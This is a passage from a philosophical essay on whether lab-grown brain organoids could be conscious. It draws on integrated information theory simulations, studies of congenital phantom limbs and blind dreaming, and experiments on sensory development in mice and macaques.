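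Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, worked through steps 2 and 3 for a row of eight simulated units, A to H. Each unit affects itself and its immediate neighbours, and all eight are off. Together, C and D make it likely that both will be off at the next moment, and even the least damaging cut would reduce this effect by 0.081. The corresponding figure for their cause is 0.052. A distinction takes the smaller of the two values, so this one has a value of 0.052. A and H are so far apart that treating them separately loses nothing, so they don't form a distinction. Of the 255 possible subsets, 133 form distinctions. Two of these, BCD and CDE, overlap at C and D, which gives a relation.

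"Cause" here means what the present state implies about the moment before, given the wiring. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that the calculation treats all possible states as equally likely beforehand, so it doesn't use the system's actual history. Swampman would therefore have the same experiences as Davidson from his first moment.

### A simulated system, disconnected and connected

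Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, applied the theory to a small simulated system, first cut off from its surroundings and then receiving stimuli. The system has 13 units, each either on or off, in three levels. The bottom level is a row of eight units that affect their neighbours and can each receive a signal from one of eight sensors. The middle level has four detectors, each of which receives input from five neighbouring units in the row. A detector usually switches on when two or three adjacent units in the middle of its five are on and the rest are off, a pattern the researchers call a segment. The single unit at the top usually switches on when any detector does, and it sends signals back down.

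The researchers call the disconnected condition "dreaming". When all 13 units were off, they found 115 distinctions, 54,432 relations and a Φ of 404.44. On this theory, a system with no activity can still have experience, because a unit that is off counts if switching it on would have made a difference to the others. The numbers are only illustrative. Even 13 units were too many for a complete calculation, so the researchers computed a representative part of the structure. They also assumed, without checking, that the system was the hardest set to divide.

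They then connected the sensors and presented the pattern 01110011, where 1 stands for an active sensor. The three adjacent 1s switched on a detector and the top unit, and the system's Φ was higher than in the dreaming state. According to the theory, the new structure corresponds to an experience of a segment at a particular place, and it would have the same meaning if the state had arisen spontaneously.

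Mayner and colleagues placed the system in different simulated environments to show how little the source of a state matters. One contained a process that regularly produced segments three units long, while another produced pure noise, in which such a segment appeared only by chance. When the segment put the system into the same state, the structure was the same in both environments. The researchers accept that the experience had nothing to represent in the noisy environment. They use "meaning" for how things are for the subject, which doesn't require the experience to refer to anything. A follower of Dretske would say this isn't content at all, so the theory answers the question about an organoid's phenomenal character more directly than the question about what its states represent.

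Recordings of an organoid might not reveal its experience, as a further comparison shows. The researchers built a second system whose detectors respond to one or three active units in the middle of their five inputs, but not to two. Both systems respond to a segment of three with exactly the same activity. Yet their cause-effect structures differed, because the detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. To read an organoid's experience, then, researchers would need to know both which cells are firing and how its cells would behave in other states.

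### How much a stimulus contributes

If dreaming and seeing can involve the same structure, the theory needs some other way to tell them apart. Mayner and colleagues use the triggering coefficient, which measures how far a stimulus brought about the current state of a group of units. Let p be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q its average probability over all possible stimuli, counted equally. The coefficient is

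t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q).

The top line measures how much the stimulus raised the probability of the state. The bottom line is the most that any stimulus could have raised it, which would happen if p were 1. Suppose that q is 1/4:

| p | log₂(p/q) | log₂(1/q) | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the top row, the stimulus guarantees the state. In the bottom row, the state is no more likely with this stimulus than on average, so t is 0. If p were only 1/8, the formula would give a negative number, and the researchers set t to 0 in such cases. In their simulation, the top unit had a coefficient of 0.83 when the segment appeared. Their figures imply that the unit was on about 87% of the time after this stimulus, compared with about 44% on average.

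The sum of each part's contribution to Φ, multiplied by its coefficient t, is called perceptual richness. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and 1 to a Φ of 4. If a stimulus fully triggers the larger part and half triggers the smaller, the richness is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If it triggers neither, the richness is 0, but Φ is still 4. The coefficient measures only how much of the structure a stimulus brought about. The structure comes from the system's wiring and current state, so it remains even when t is 0 for every part. The theory describes a pure dream this way, and it would describe a conscious organoid with no senses in the same way.

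A related measure, matching, measures how well a system suits an environment. To calculate it, the researchers present a sequence of stimuli and add up the richness of everything the sequence triggers in the system, counting each distinction or relation only once, then subtract the result for random stimuli. In 32 trials of four stimuli, each system had higher matching with the environment whose typical patterns suited its detectors.

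A brain that has adapted to its surroundings should have high matching. A never-connected system has no triggered structures to measure, but this does not lower its Φ. If someone later gave an organoid a camera, the organoid's matching might be close to zero, but on this theory it could still have been having rich experiences all along.

### Felt space and the wiring of an organoid

The theory's most developed account of a specific content of experience concerns space. When we look at a wall, it seems to extend in every direction even if it is blank. Haun and Tononi analyse this extendedness in terms of "spots", regions of any size that we could pick out. Every spot overlaps itself and partly overlaps other spots. Where two spots overlap, the shared region is also a spot, and so is the larger region they form together. Every spot contains smaller spots or lies within larger ones.

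The row of eight units has a structure of the same form. For example, CDE and DEF overlap in DE, which is itself a distinction, and combine into CDEF, which is another. Of the 133 distinctions, 117 fit the pattern. Haun and Tononi then scrambled the connections without changing the number of units or connections. The scrambled network had more distinctions (153), but none fit the pattern. They argue that a two-dimensional grid would work the same way as the row, and that parts of the visual cortex and the cortex's body maps have roughly this kind of wiring.

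Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, compared a grid with a "map", whose units each receive a signal from one sensor but, unlike the grid's, don't affect their neighbours. Both could turn a simulated eye towards a bright dot equally well. The seven-unit grid formed a single structure with 79 distinctions, whereas the map consisted of seven separate units. According to the theory, only the grid could support an experience of the dot's location. Someone who ties content to use would have trouble finding any difference between the two systems.

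The theory's predictions for an organoid depend on its wiring. If its neurons formed a grid with suitable connections between neighbours, and the grid belonged to the set that was hardest to divide, the organoid would have an experience of extended space. It would not need eyes, and its neurons would not have to be firing, as long as they could fire. A drug that prevented them from firing would end the experience. If the connections were random, the organoid might still be conscious, but it would not experience extended space. If the tissue consisted of groups of neurons that barely affected one another, it would contain at most several very simple subjects.

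Under the theory, what the ambiguous line of cells would have represented in an animal, whether movement or a rising tone, does not affect the experience. In *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi argue that connections running mainly in one direction produce a feeling of time passing, because the causes and effects of each distinction fall on different units. The line would therefore contribute a feeling of flow if influence ran one way along it, and a feeling of extension if influence ran equally both ways. A one-way line would have to belong to a larger network with return connections, because it would not form a unified system on its own.

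This partly removes the ambiguity in other structural theories, but it doesn't tell us whether the organoid would see a colour or feel a pain. Haun and Tononi think visual space and felt bodily space have the same kind of structure, so a grid alone would not determine which of them the organoid experienced. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) suggest that colours and similar qualities come from small, tightly interconnected groups of neurons. They describe this as speculative, because we can't break down redness by introspection as we can a region of space. They treat the pain of a bee sting as a compound of a burning quality, a place in the body, a duration, unpleasantness and an urge to withdraw. The theory doesn't yet have a worked-out account of the unpleasantness, which is what anyone worried about an organoid's welfare would most want to know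 about.

Some evidence supports the account of space. In an experiment that Haun and Tononi describe, researchers repeatedly flashed two points at the same time to strengthen the connections between the matching places in the visual cortex. Afterwards, points at nearby positions looked closer together. People with damage to one side of the visual cortex may also be unaware that part of their visual field is missing, as if that part of space had ceased to exist for them. These findings suggest that cortical wiring affects how people experience space. But someone who thinks experience depends on what the brain does with its signals could accept the findings too, because a change in wiring also changes how the brain processes those signals.

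Haun and Tononi also predict that if surgeons added an organoid to a person's visual cortex in the right way, the person's experience of space would expand. The person could report any change, unlike an organoid in a dish. But even a positive result would be about tissue that had become part of a brain with a long past.

### Computers

The theory is much less favourable to computers than to organoids. Mayner and colleagues think ordinary computers are poorly suited to supporting a high Φ because their parts are highly modular and mostly pass signals in one direction. Even a computer that behaved just like a person would have this limitation. Shanahan reports in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude that a digital simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

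The theory applies its calculation to the physical parts of the machine, such as its transistors, not to the units that a program describes. So it makes little difference whether engineers train a network on photographs or on noise, or leave it untrained. On conventional hardware, none of these networks would have experiences like ours. By contrast, Croxford and Bayne think a laptop has a better claim to represent things than an organoid does.

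Different hardware could change the theory's verdict. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch accept that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness. If an engineer built Haun and Tononi's row of eight units as a physical circuit, and it was harder to divide than any overlapping set of units, the theory seems to imply that the circuit would have a faint experience of space. Many people will find this hard to believe, and it makes the theory's case that organoids could be conscious less persuasive.

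### Whether the environment makes experience specific

Lopez and Montemayor (2024), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object that the theory leaves out the main reason perception is so specific. Someone facing a real tiger can see the position of its paws, the angle of its head and how red its coat is, but in a dream many of these details may be undefined. They argue that the real tiger supplies the detail, whereas the theory counts only what happens within the system.

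Lopez and Montemayor consider two replies that a supporter of integrated information theory could give. The first is that a vague dream is just as specific as a clear perception in the relevant sense, because each is the particular experience it is. The second is that the brain's causal structure is simpler during a dream. They find the second reply more promising, but doubt that anyone can explain the difference in structure without mentioning input from the environment. They suggest that the theory needs an account of attention, which selects the input that gets in.

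A supporter can accept that input explains why the brain has a richer structure when someone sees a tiger, but still deny that the input is part of the experience, since a cause need not be part of its effect. More information in the stimulus also doesn't always lead to a richer experience. Mayner and colleagues point out that television static is statistically more varied than the frames of a film but means much less to the viewer. In an earlier brain-scanning study, members of Tononi's group found that cortical activity was more varied during a film than during static, and more varied when the film's scenes were in order than when they were scrambled. How much a stimulus means to someone seems to depend heavily on the brain that receives it.

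Haun and Tononi argue that if a dream of a starry sky feels spatial, something in the brain at that moment must make it feel that way, since no sky is present. They admit that evolution, development and learning shaped the brain's wiring, but they think explaining an experience requires identifying what in the brain corresponds to it at the time, which is a separate matter from how the wiring came about.

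The argument from dreams is a good answer to Lopez and Montemayor for a sleeping person. It is weaker for a system with no past, because everyone who dreams has a past, and Dretske's appeal to evolved functions can also explain their dreams. To extend the argument to an organoid, Haun and Tononi need the premise that only present structure matters, which dreams can't establish.

Even if the premise is true, an organoid may lack the structure for an experience like ours. Mayner and colleagues observe that we dream of people, places and colours because our brains have absorbed so much about the world. They think systems with a large repertoire of meanings normally arise through adaptation to a rich environment. They also describe how a brain could lose touch with its surroundings if spontaneous activity guided its learning. Neurons that happened to fire together would strengthen their connections,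 whether or not their firing matched anything outside the brain. On their account, waking experience strengthens the useful connections, and sleep weakens the rest.

An organoid can learn only from its own activity, so nothing would favour connections that reflect an outside world. Its genes might still produce something like a grid, which would be enough for a feeling of extension. Beyond that, the theory gives us reason to expect an experience that is specific but unlike anything we could name.

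### Doubts about the axioms

All of these predictions depend on the theory's starting points, which critics dispute. Barrett, Anil Seth and colleagues are sympathetic to the theory and regard its account of space as a notable achievement. But they point out that one of its axioms, exclusion, is not obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption. Exclusion implies that when someone has an experience, no slightly smaller or larger experience occurs in the same place. This matters a great deal for an organoid, because without exclusion the same tissue could have many overlapping experiences, and there would be no single answer to what it is like to be that organoid.

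Supporters derive physical conditions for consciousness from the axioms, and Mayner and colleagues treat those conditions as sufficient. That is a further assumption, because even if every experience is unified, it doesn't follow that every unified physical system has an experience.

Barrett and colleagues add that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems. Its value depends on how researchers divide the system into units, how long a time step they use and what they count as a state of each unit. Under the theory, the correct choices are the ones that give the highest value, but nobody has found them for any real system. The measures researchers use in practice, such as the perturbational complexity index, are stand-ins for Φ. They fit the general idea that consciousness needs integration, but also fit rival theories.

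*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023) discusses human neurons in a dish that learned to move a paddle in a simple video game. It concludes that, of the theories it considers, only integrated information theory allows such a culture to be conscious, because the culture's Φ is above zero. This goes further than the evidence allows. Nobody has calculated the culture's Φ, and a value above zero would not reveal what its experience was like. The culture also received signals about the ball, so it had already been connected to a world.

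## Reports from people born without a sense or a limb

An organoid can't report anything, and everyone who reports a dream has had sensory input. But some people have never had one particular kind of input. A woman born without forearms has never touched anything with her fingers, and a man blind from birth has never seen a colour. If the content of an experience can come only from the person's own past input, she shouldn't feel fingers and he shouldn't see colours, even in a dream. One clear case of such an experience would count heavily against this requirement.

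Finding that the woman feels fingers would not decide between the remaining theories. Dretske could accept it because natural selection gave the hand area of the cortex its function long before she was born. An internalist could accept it too, if her cortex had the right organisation. Finding that she feels nothing would be less informative, since internalists could say that this organisation never formed without signals from a hand.

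### Phantoms of limbs that never grew

Most people who lose an arm or leg still feel that it is there. The traditional explanation of these phantom limbs is that the brain retains something from when the limb existed, which can't explain a phantom of a limb that never grew. In 1997, Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported a survey of 125 people who were born without a limb or lost one before the age of six. Forty-one had phantoms, including 15 who had never had the limb. These 15 could describe its size, shape, position and movements, and about one in five of them said it hurt. The researchers put the rate of phantoms among people born without a limb at 20% or more.

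Other surveys have found fewer phantoms in people born without a limb. *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees* (Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 60 people aged 8 to 18 by questionnaire and follow-up telephone call. Only two of the 27 who were born without a limb had phantom sensations, compared with 23 of the 33 who had lost one through surgery or an accident. The true rate among those born without a limb may be even lower, because five parents declined to take part, saying their child was born without the limb and had no phantom. *Prevalence of phantom phenomena in congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 99 adults born without a limb and 153 who lost one before the age of six. Phantom pain was rare both in people born without a limb and in those who lost one before the age of five.

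Most people born without a limb have no phantom of it, but a few apparently do. In *Beyond re-membering* (2000), Peter Brugger and colleagues studied A.Z., a woman born without forearms or legs who has vivid phantoms of all four limbs. When she moved her phantom hands in a brain scanner, activity increased in premotor and parietal cortex, which are involved in planning movements and keeping track of the body, but not in the primary areas that control muscles and receive touch. Magnetic pulses applied to her sensorimotor cortex consistently made her feel the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side.

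A.Z. also judged whether drawings showed left or right hands and feet. People with ordinary limbs take longer when a drawing is upside down, as if they had to turn their own hand to match it, and she did too. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on how she describes her phantoms.

Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger (2005), in *Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands*, showed people two alternating photographs of someone whose arm or hand was in a different position in each. When the photographs alternate quickly, the arm seems to jump along the shortest path, even if no real joint could move that way. When they alternate slowly, people with arms tend to see a longer path that a real arm could follow. A.Z. showed the same pattern as six people with arms. C.L., a man born without arms who has never had a phantom, saw the impossible path at every speed. A.Z. seems to have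 some practical grasp of how arms move, although she has never moved a forearm. With only one person of each kind, the experiment can't show whether her phantoms gave her this grasp or the grasp gave rise to her phantoms.

Magnetic pulses don't produce phantoms in everyone. Reilly and Sirigu (2011), in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, stimulated the arm and hand region in four women aged 25 to 38 who had never felt a phantom. They told the women to expect that they might briefly feel the missing hand. The pulses made muscles in the stump twitch, but no one felt a hand. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation as evidenced from acquired and congenital handlessness* compared people born with one hand with people who had lost a hand. Those born with one hand had no phantom sensations, and the map of the missing fingers in their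 touch cortex was much weaker than in those who had lost a hand.

### An inherited body plan or a learned one

Melzack's explanation is that genes lay down a network across much of the brain that produces the feeling of having a body, and that sensory input then modifies it. He calls this network the neuromatrix. Melzack and Katz write in *Amputation and phantom limb pain* that input can trigger or alter the network's activity but isn't essential for any quality of bodily experience. If this is right, at least one kind of specific content would come from inherited history alone, which is very relevant to never-connected systems.

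Two kinds of case support him. The Psychologist describes R.N., a woman born with three fingers and a rudimentary thumb on her right hand. Surgeons amputated the hand after she was in a car crash at 18, and she then felt a phantom with five fingers, though some were too short. Reilly and Sirigu mention at least three people born without a limb who first felt a phantom as adults, after a minor operation or injury. Some representation of the limb seems to have been there all along.

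But all these people could have learned about hands in other ways. Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, name seeing other people's bodies as the main alternative to an innate plan. The same brain areas take part in performing an action and watching someone else perform it, so a lifetime of watching hands might produce the feeling of having one. Melzack's own survey included a 14-year-old boy who felt his missing hand when he played with friends and looked at their arms. *A critical review of congenital phantom limb cases and a developmental theory* (2006) collects the known cases and argues that learning before and after birth could explain all of them.

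Watching other people's limbs can't fully explain phantoms, since C.L. has watched other people's arms all his life and has no phantom. Funk and colleagues point out that if seeing limbs were enough, every sighted person born without one would have a phantom. They suggest that observation may produce a phantom only in brains with rich connections between seeing a movement and planning it.

Alternatively, the brain might copy the limb on the other side. This could explain R.N.'s five fingers if her left hand was normal, but A.Z. has no hand or foot to copy. Her short upper arms may contribute to her phantoms. When a tram stops suddenly and she reaches for a handrail, she feels her phantom hand where the stump touches the rail.

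Melzack and Katz report that a phantom can also take on the shape of an artificial limb. But three of the four women in Reilly and Sirigu's study wore a cosmetic hand every day and never developed a phantom, so wearing a prosthesis isn't enough to produce one either.

The evidence seems to best fit a mixed account, in which genes provide a rough plan of the body that rarely produces experience on its own. Reilly and Sirigu similarly conclude that the motor cortex may contain a ready-made representation of a limb, but that this representation needs the experience of moving to become active. A phantom hand in someone born blind and without that hand would be much better evidence for a purely innate plan, although even that person could have learned about hands by holding other people's.

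A.Z.'s phantom limbs also make it more credible that an organoid could inherit a map of the body, since she is the nearest human counterpart to such an organoid. But her brain has everything that normally uses such a map, including premotor and parietal areas that are active when she moves her phantoms. She therefore meets Croxford and Bayne's requirement for a consumer, which an organoid with only the map would not.

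The painful phantoms in these surveys cannot show whether someone who had never been hurt could feel pain. In the study by Wilkins and colleagues, only one child born without a limb had phantom pain, which the child described as throbbing, sore and spasm-like. This child also had pain in the stump and elsewhere, so only the location of the phantom pain was new.

### Dreams of an intact body

In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025) asked people who were born without a limb or lost one early in life whether their bodies were ever intact in their dreams. They compared the answers with those of people who had lost a limb as adults.

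| When the limb was lost | People | Dreamed of an intact body |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from birth | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Birth to 2 years | 35 | 11 (31%) |
| 3 to 4 years | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| 5 to 6 years | 38 | 20 (53%) |
| After 18 years | 1,533 | 1,151 (75%) |
| Missing from birth, with later surgery on the limb | 25 | 12 (48%) |

The rise around the age of three suggests that the experience of having the limb matters. Adults remember little from before that age, so those who lost a limb earlier may have no usable memory of it. Still, 15 of the 50 people born without a limb dreamed of having it. None of the 50 had phantom pain, so the dreams can't be a by-product of it.

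An innate body plan could explain the 15, but so could seeing other people. Diers and colleagues mention two earlier studies of people paralysed from birth, who mostly recalled dreams in which they weren't disabled, and either explanation could account for those dreams too. The answers are also rough, because people estimated from memory what share of their dreams was of each kind, and those born without the limb couldn't say what their body had been like in about 70% of their dreams.

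### Whether people blind from birth see in dreams

Someone born without a hand can see other people's hands, but someone born blind has no comparable way to find out what red looks like. A visual dream in someone born blind would therefore be more surprising than a phantom finger in someone born without a hand. According to the older view, which Diers and colleagues repeat, people who lose their sight after about age seven keep having visual dreams, and people blind from birth have none.

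*Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People* challenges this with 180 dream reports from an online collection, from seven people blind from birth. The reports contained more sounds, textures, smells and tastes than those of sighted people, but some also contained apparently visual imagery. A systematic review, *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, describes several studies with similar results. In one, people blind from birth drew scenes from their dreams about as accurately as sighted people did, though with less detail and in a slightly more symbolic style.

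The drawings are good evidence that these dreams have a spatial layout, but not that they contain anything only sight provides. A person can learn the shape of a table by running her hands along it, then dream of it and draw it. The drawing would not show whether the dream table looked like anything or had a colour.

The verbal reports have a different problem, which is that blind people learn to talk from people who see. They say "I saw my sister yesterday" about a visit, so if they use the same vocabulary for a dream, it tells us little about whether the dream was visual. The review mentions a study whose blind participants described objects and scenes in such rich visual language that listeners began to doubt they were blind. The review treats this as support for visual dreams, but it seems to be a reason to doubt the reports. Another apparent counterexample in the review, a man who went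 completely blind at four, had years of sight to draw on.

For now, the dream studies support the claim that people can dream of shapes and places without ever having seen any, but they give little reason to think that anyone has dreamed of a colour without having seen one. A theory that bases experience on a person's own history predicts this. Internalists can explain it too, because a visual cortex that never receives visual signals develops differently.

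### Touch in the visual cortex

The visual cortex of a person blind from birth becomes active when the person reads Braille, recognises objects by touch or tells sounds apart, and this activity helps with such tasks. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes a skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, who suddenly lost the ability to read after damage to the visual cortex on both sides. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, magnetic pulses over this region make people who went blind early worse at identifying Braille, locating sounds and remembering words, but have no such effect on sighted people.

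Researchers can ask what activity in the visual cortex feels like to someone who has never seen. Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, draw on an experiment in which pulses disturbed the visual cortex of people blind from an early age while they read Braille. The readers made mistakes and reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense, so the disturbance affected what they felt under their fingers.

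Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and colleagues used pulses when nothing was touching the skin. In 2006, they reported on blind people who had trained with a device that turns camera images into patterns of mild electric stimulation on the tongue. After the training, pulses over the visual cortex made some of them feel tingling on the tongue, in places that depended on the site of the pulse. In 2008, the group found that the same method made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers. Sighted people who received the pulses reported only flashes of light. The blind participants who read Braille more tended to have more sites that produced finger sensations.

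This result challenges a simple evolutionary theory of content, on which the visual cortex inherits the function of indicating visible things. On that theory, activity there should represent light, or at least not fingertips. In sighted adults the activity accompanies seeing flashes, but in some people who have never seen, it accompanies feeling touches on the part of the body they use to explore the world. Dretske could answer that in blind people this cortex acquires a new function by learning, but that answer makes the individual's own history more important.

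In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience of Seeing in People with Blindness*, 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people spent three months learning to recognise shapes by touch. Seven of the blind people spontaneously reported seeing flashes of light that matched the touches, and only those seven showed activity in the visual cortex on an electroencephalogram. If any of the seven had been totally blind from birth, they would have had a visual experience without ever having seen. The result would be much less surprising if all seven had once been able to see, because their visual cortex would already have produced visual experiences.

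### Cortex that keeps its usual character and cortex that changes

When signals from a new source reach an area of cortex, Hurley and Noë distinguish two things that can happen. They call it cortical dominance if the area keeps producing its usual kind of experience, and cortical deference if the experience takes on the character of the new source. A Braille reader's visual cortex shows deference, because it now produces experiences of touch. Hurley and Noë think deference probably also occurs in ferrets whose optic nerves researchers redirected to the hearing cortex when the animals were newborn.

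Synaesthesia may be an example of dominance. Some people see a colour whenever they hear a certain word, and brain scans show activity in an area associated with colour vision while they listen. The area still seems to produce an experience of colour even though the signals come from hearing.

Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance is now less secure. After an amputation, some people who are touched on the face also feel a touch on the missing hand. The standard explanation was that signals from the face had spread into the neighbouring hand area of the cortex, which still produced feelings of a hand. *Against cortical reorganisation* objects that the original studies asked people directly about their phantom hands and didn't control for suggestion. *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation* compared 13 amputees with two control groups: 12 people born with one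 hand and 14 with two. The amputees were no more likely than the others to feel such touches mainly on the missing or less-used hand. So the effect may not show anything about what happens to deprived cortex.

It isn't clear why cortex defers in some cases and not others. Timing may be the reason, since a young brain might adapt to new input while a mature one does not. But Hurley and Noë point out that synaesthesia may begin early and still looks like dominance. Their own proposal is a version of the sensorimotor theory, which counts against an organoid having experience. But according to *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, Noë allows that a disembodied brain might support some kind of experience, though probably not the rich and stable kind that people usually have.

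As Hurley and Noë acknowledge, deference doesn't refute phenomenal internalism. The same brain area can have different wiring and patterns of activity in two people, so these internal differences could explain why their experiences differ. But deference does rule out inferring the kind of experience from the location of the tissue. Finding markers of visual cortex in an organoid wouldn't show that any experience it had must be visual, just as activity in a blind Braille reader's visual cortex doesn't show that she sees the page.

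### Implants and restored sight

A device that stimulates the visual cortex directly could give a clearer answer than brief magnetic pulses, because the person could live with it for years. Koff (2026), in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*, describes six-year results from the first human study of the Orion implant, in which profoundly blind participants gained some useful vision and the device remained safe. But such trials have concentrated on people who could once see, in whom every theory would predict flashes of light.

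Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has a similar device called Blindsight. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight implant could help fully blind patients see again* (2026) reported in January that the company had not yet implanted it in a person and was waiting for approval. Aish's *Neuralink's Next Frontier* (2026) reported that the device is meant to work even for people blind from birth, but no published result from a cortical implant appears to establish what someone who has never seen would experience.

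The prediction has been neither confirmed nor refuted. If the person saw flashes, her visual cortex would have kept an ability that no input had ever exercised, which would count against the requirement of own history. The Braille studies suggest she might instead feel touches on her fingers, at least at first.

In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported on five young people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had gained sight through surgery, most of whom had been blind from birth because of cataracts. Within two days of surgery, they could match one seen shape to another about 92% of the time and one felt shape to another about 98% of the time. When they had to pick out by sight a shape they had just felt, they scored 58%, close to guessing. Those the researchers retested did much better within days or weeks.

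So these children could see shapes almost as soon as light reached their eyes properly, but didn't immediately recognise them as the shapes they knew by touch. In 2015, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues found that nine newly sighted children, aged 8 to 16, immediately experienced two well-known illusions about the lengths of lines. Many people had thought that such illusions come from years of looking at three-dimensional scenes. Some of the organisation of visual experience seems to be in place before any detailed visual input arrives.

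This counts against the view that a visual experience needs a long history of similar ones, but not against weaker requirements such as Lalor's, which a moment of contact with the world can satisfy. Also, the children had always had some visual input, since most people with dense cataracts can tell light from dark.

### One missing channel

Everyone in these studies lacked only one channel to the world. A.Z. has never had fingers, but she sees hands every day and moves her upper arms. People blind from birth walk through rooms, handle objects and hear where sounds come from. Their visual cortex has received signals about the world throughout their lives, though not from their eyes. An innate plan may partly explain these people's experiences, but it developed in a brain that their body and environment were also shaping.

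This also limits the negative findings. When someone is born without a hand, signals from the rest of the arm can take over the part of the cortex that would have served the hand. In A.Z., movements of the upper arm activated the hand area. Competition may therefore partly explain the weak finger maps in people born with one hand. In an organoid, no outside signals compete for the tissue, so an inherited plan might fade from lack of use, but signals from another body part would not displace it.

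Language also makes these reports hard to interpret. A.Z. learned the word "finger" from people who have fingers, and a blind man learned "red" from people who see. Researchers can compare A.Z.'s reports that her phantom fingers are moving with reaction times and brain scans, but they have so far had no equivalent check for a blind man who says he dreamed of a red door. He knows that red is the colour of blood and fire engines, that it is supposed to be warm and striking, and that it is closer to orange than to green. He could therefore describe the dream well without having had any experience that a sighted person would call red. If he did have one, he would have no earlier experience of red by which to recognise it.

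## Laboratory experiments on brains and organoids that develop without sensory input

Unlike the blind man who says he dreamed of a red door, animals and organoids haven't learned words from people who can see. They also can't report anything, but researchers can control what reaches the developing tissue and then record from its cells.

Both internalists and people who rely on inherited history need to know how much structure nervous tissue develops without sensory input. If isolated tissue grew only random connections, neither group would have much reason to expect an organoid to experience anything in particular.

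"Without input" can mean several things. A mouse pup with closed eyes sees nothing, but its brain still receives signals from its retinas. The neurons in an organoid receive signals only from one another. In some genetically altered mice, neurons can't pass signals to one another in the usual way.

### Waves in the retina before the eyes open

Mouse pups open their eyes about two weeks after birth. Until then, waves of activity that are not caused by any pattern of light travel across their retinas. Williams reports in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that the waves at first move in random directions, but begin to flow consistently in one direction in the days before the eyes open. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* that this pattern resembles how a scene moves across the retina when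 a mouse runs forward.

The direction of the waves depends on the same retinal circuitry that adult mice use to detect motion. When Ge and colleagues disrupted this circuitry, cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals react to what they see, developed altered responses to movement.

Retinal waves in newborn mice are a good example of inherited history. A pup has never seen the ground go by, but its ancestors did, and natural selection seems to have produced a retina that simulates this motion before the pup can see. On an evolutionary theory of content, the pup's motion-detecting cells could already have the function of indicating movement, even though nothing has yet moved in front of its eyes. AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see* compares the waves to dreaming of walking through a world the mice haven't yet experienced.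 But the researchers measured neural activity, and nobody knows whether a pup experiences anything when a wave passes. The pup is also already connected to the world, since it can smell its mother and feel its littermates.

It is also unclear how much the resemblance to forward motion matters. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development* describes mice that lack one type of retinal wave during the first week after birth. Their retinas could barely distinguish directions of horizontal movement. Yet between the ninth and eleventh days, their waves favoured the usual direction just as strongly as those of normal mice. So at least in the retina, waves that flow in the usual direction aren't enough for this ability to develop normally. Visual experience made little difference, since the direction-sensitive cells matured normally in mice that had none. Spontaneous activity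 is clearly important here, but the researchers could not explain how it contributes.

A typical organoid has no retina, so it receives no retinal waves. If the visual cortex relies on these waves to organise itself, an organoid made only of cortical tissue lacks a source of structure that even a blind pup has.

### Monkeys raised without seeing a face

Movement is fairly simple to detect. To test whether the brain also comes prepared for something as specific as a face, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques that never saw a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could still hear and smell them. Their surroundings were otherwise varied, with toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and daily play with the staff.

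The researchers scanned these monkeys and four normally raised controls while they looked at pictures. Normally raised macaques develop face patches, small regions of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, over their first five or six months. All four controls had them by 200 days. In the deprived monkeys, responses that favoured faces were weak, inconsistent or absent. The researchers checked this by comparing each monkey's maps from different sessions, leaving out the parts of the cortex that responded to objects. The average correlation between sessions was 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys.

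The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal, with regions for bodies and scenes in the usual places. The monkeys had seen plenty of hands, both their own and the staff's, and their hand regions were, if anything, larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202 in the controls.

They also had a normal map of the visual field, in which neighbouring parts of the cortex respond to neighbouring places in the scene. The same group had previously found such a map in newborn macaques. Arcaro and colleagues propose that face patches arise when a young monkey looks at faces, repeatedly stimulating the part of this map that serves the centre of gaze. On their account, the map determines where face patches form, and the cortex there comes to prefer faces through experience. This suggests that a brain might inherit a layout for visual space without inheriting categories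 of things to see.

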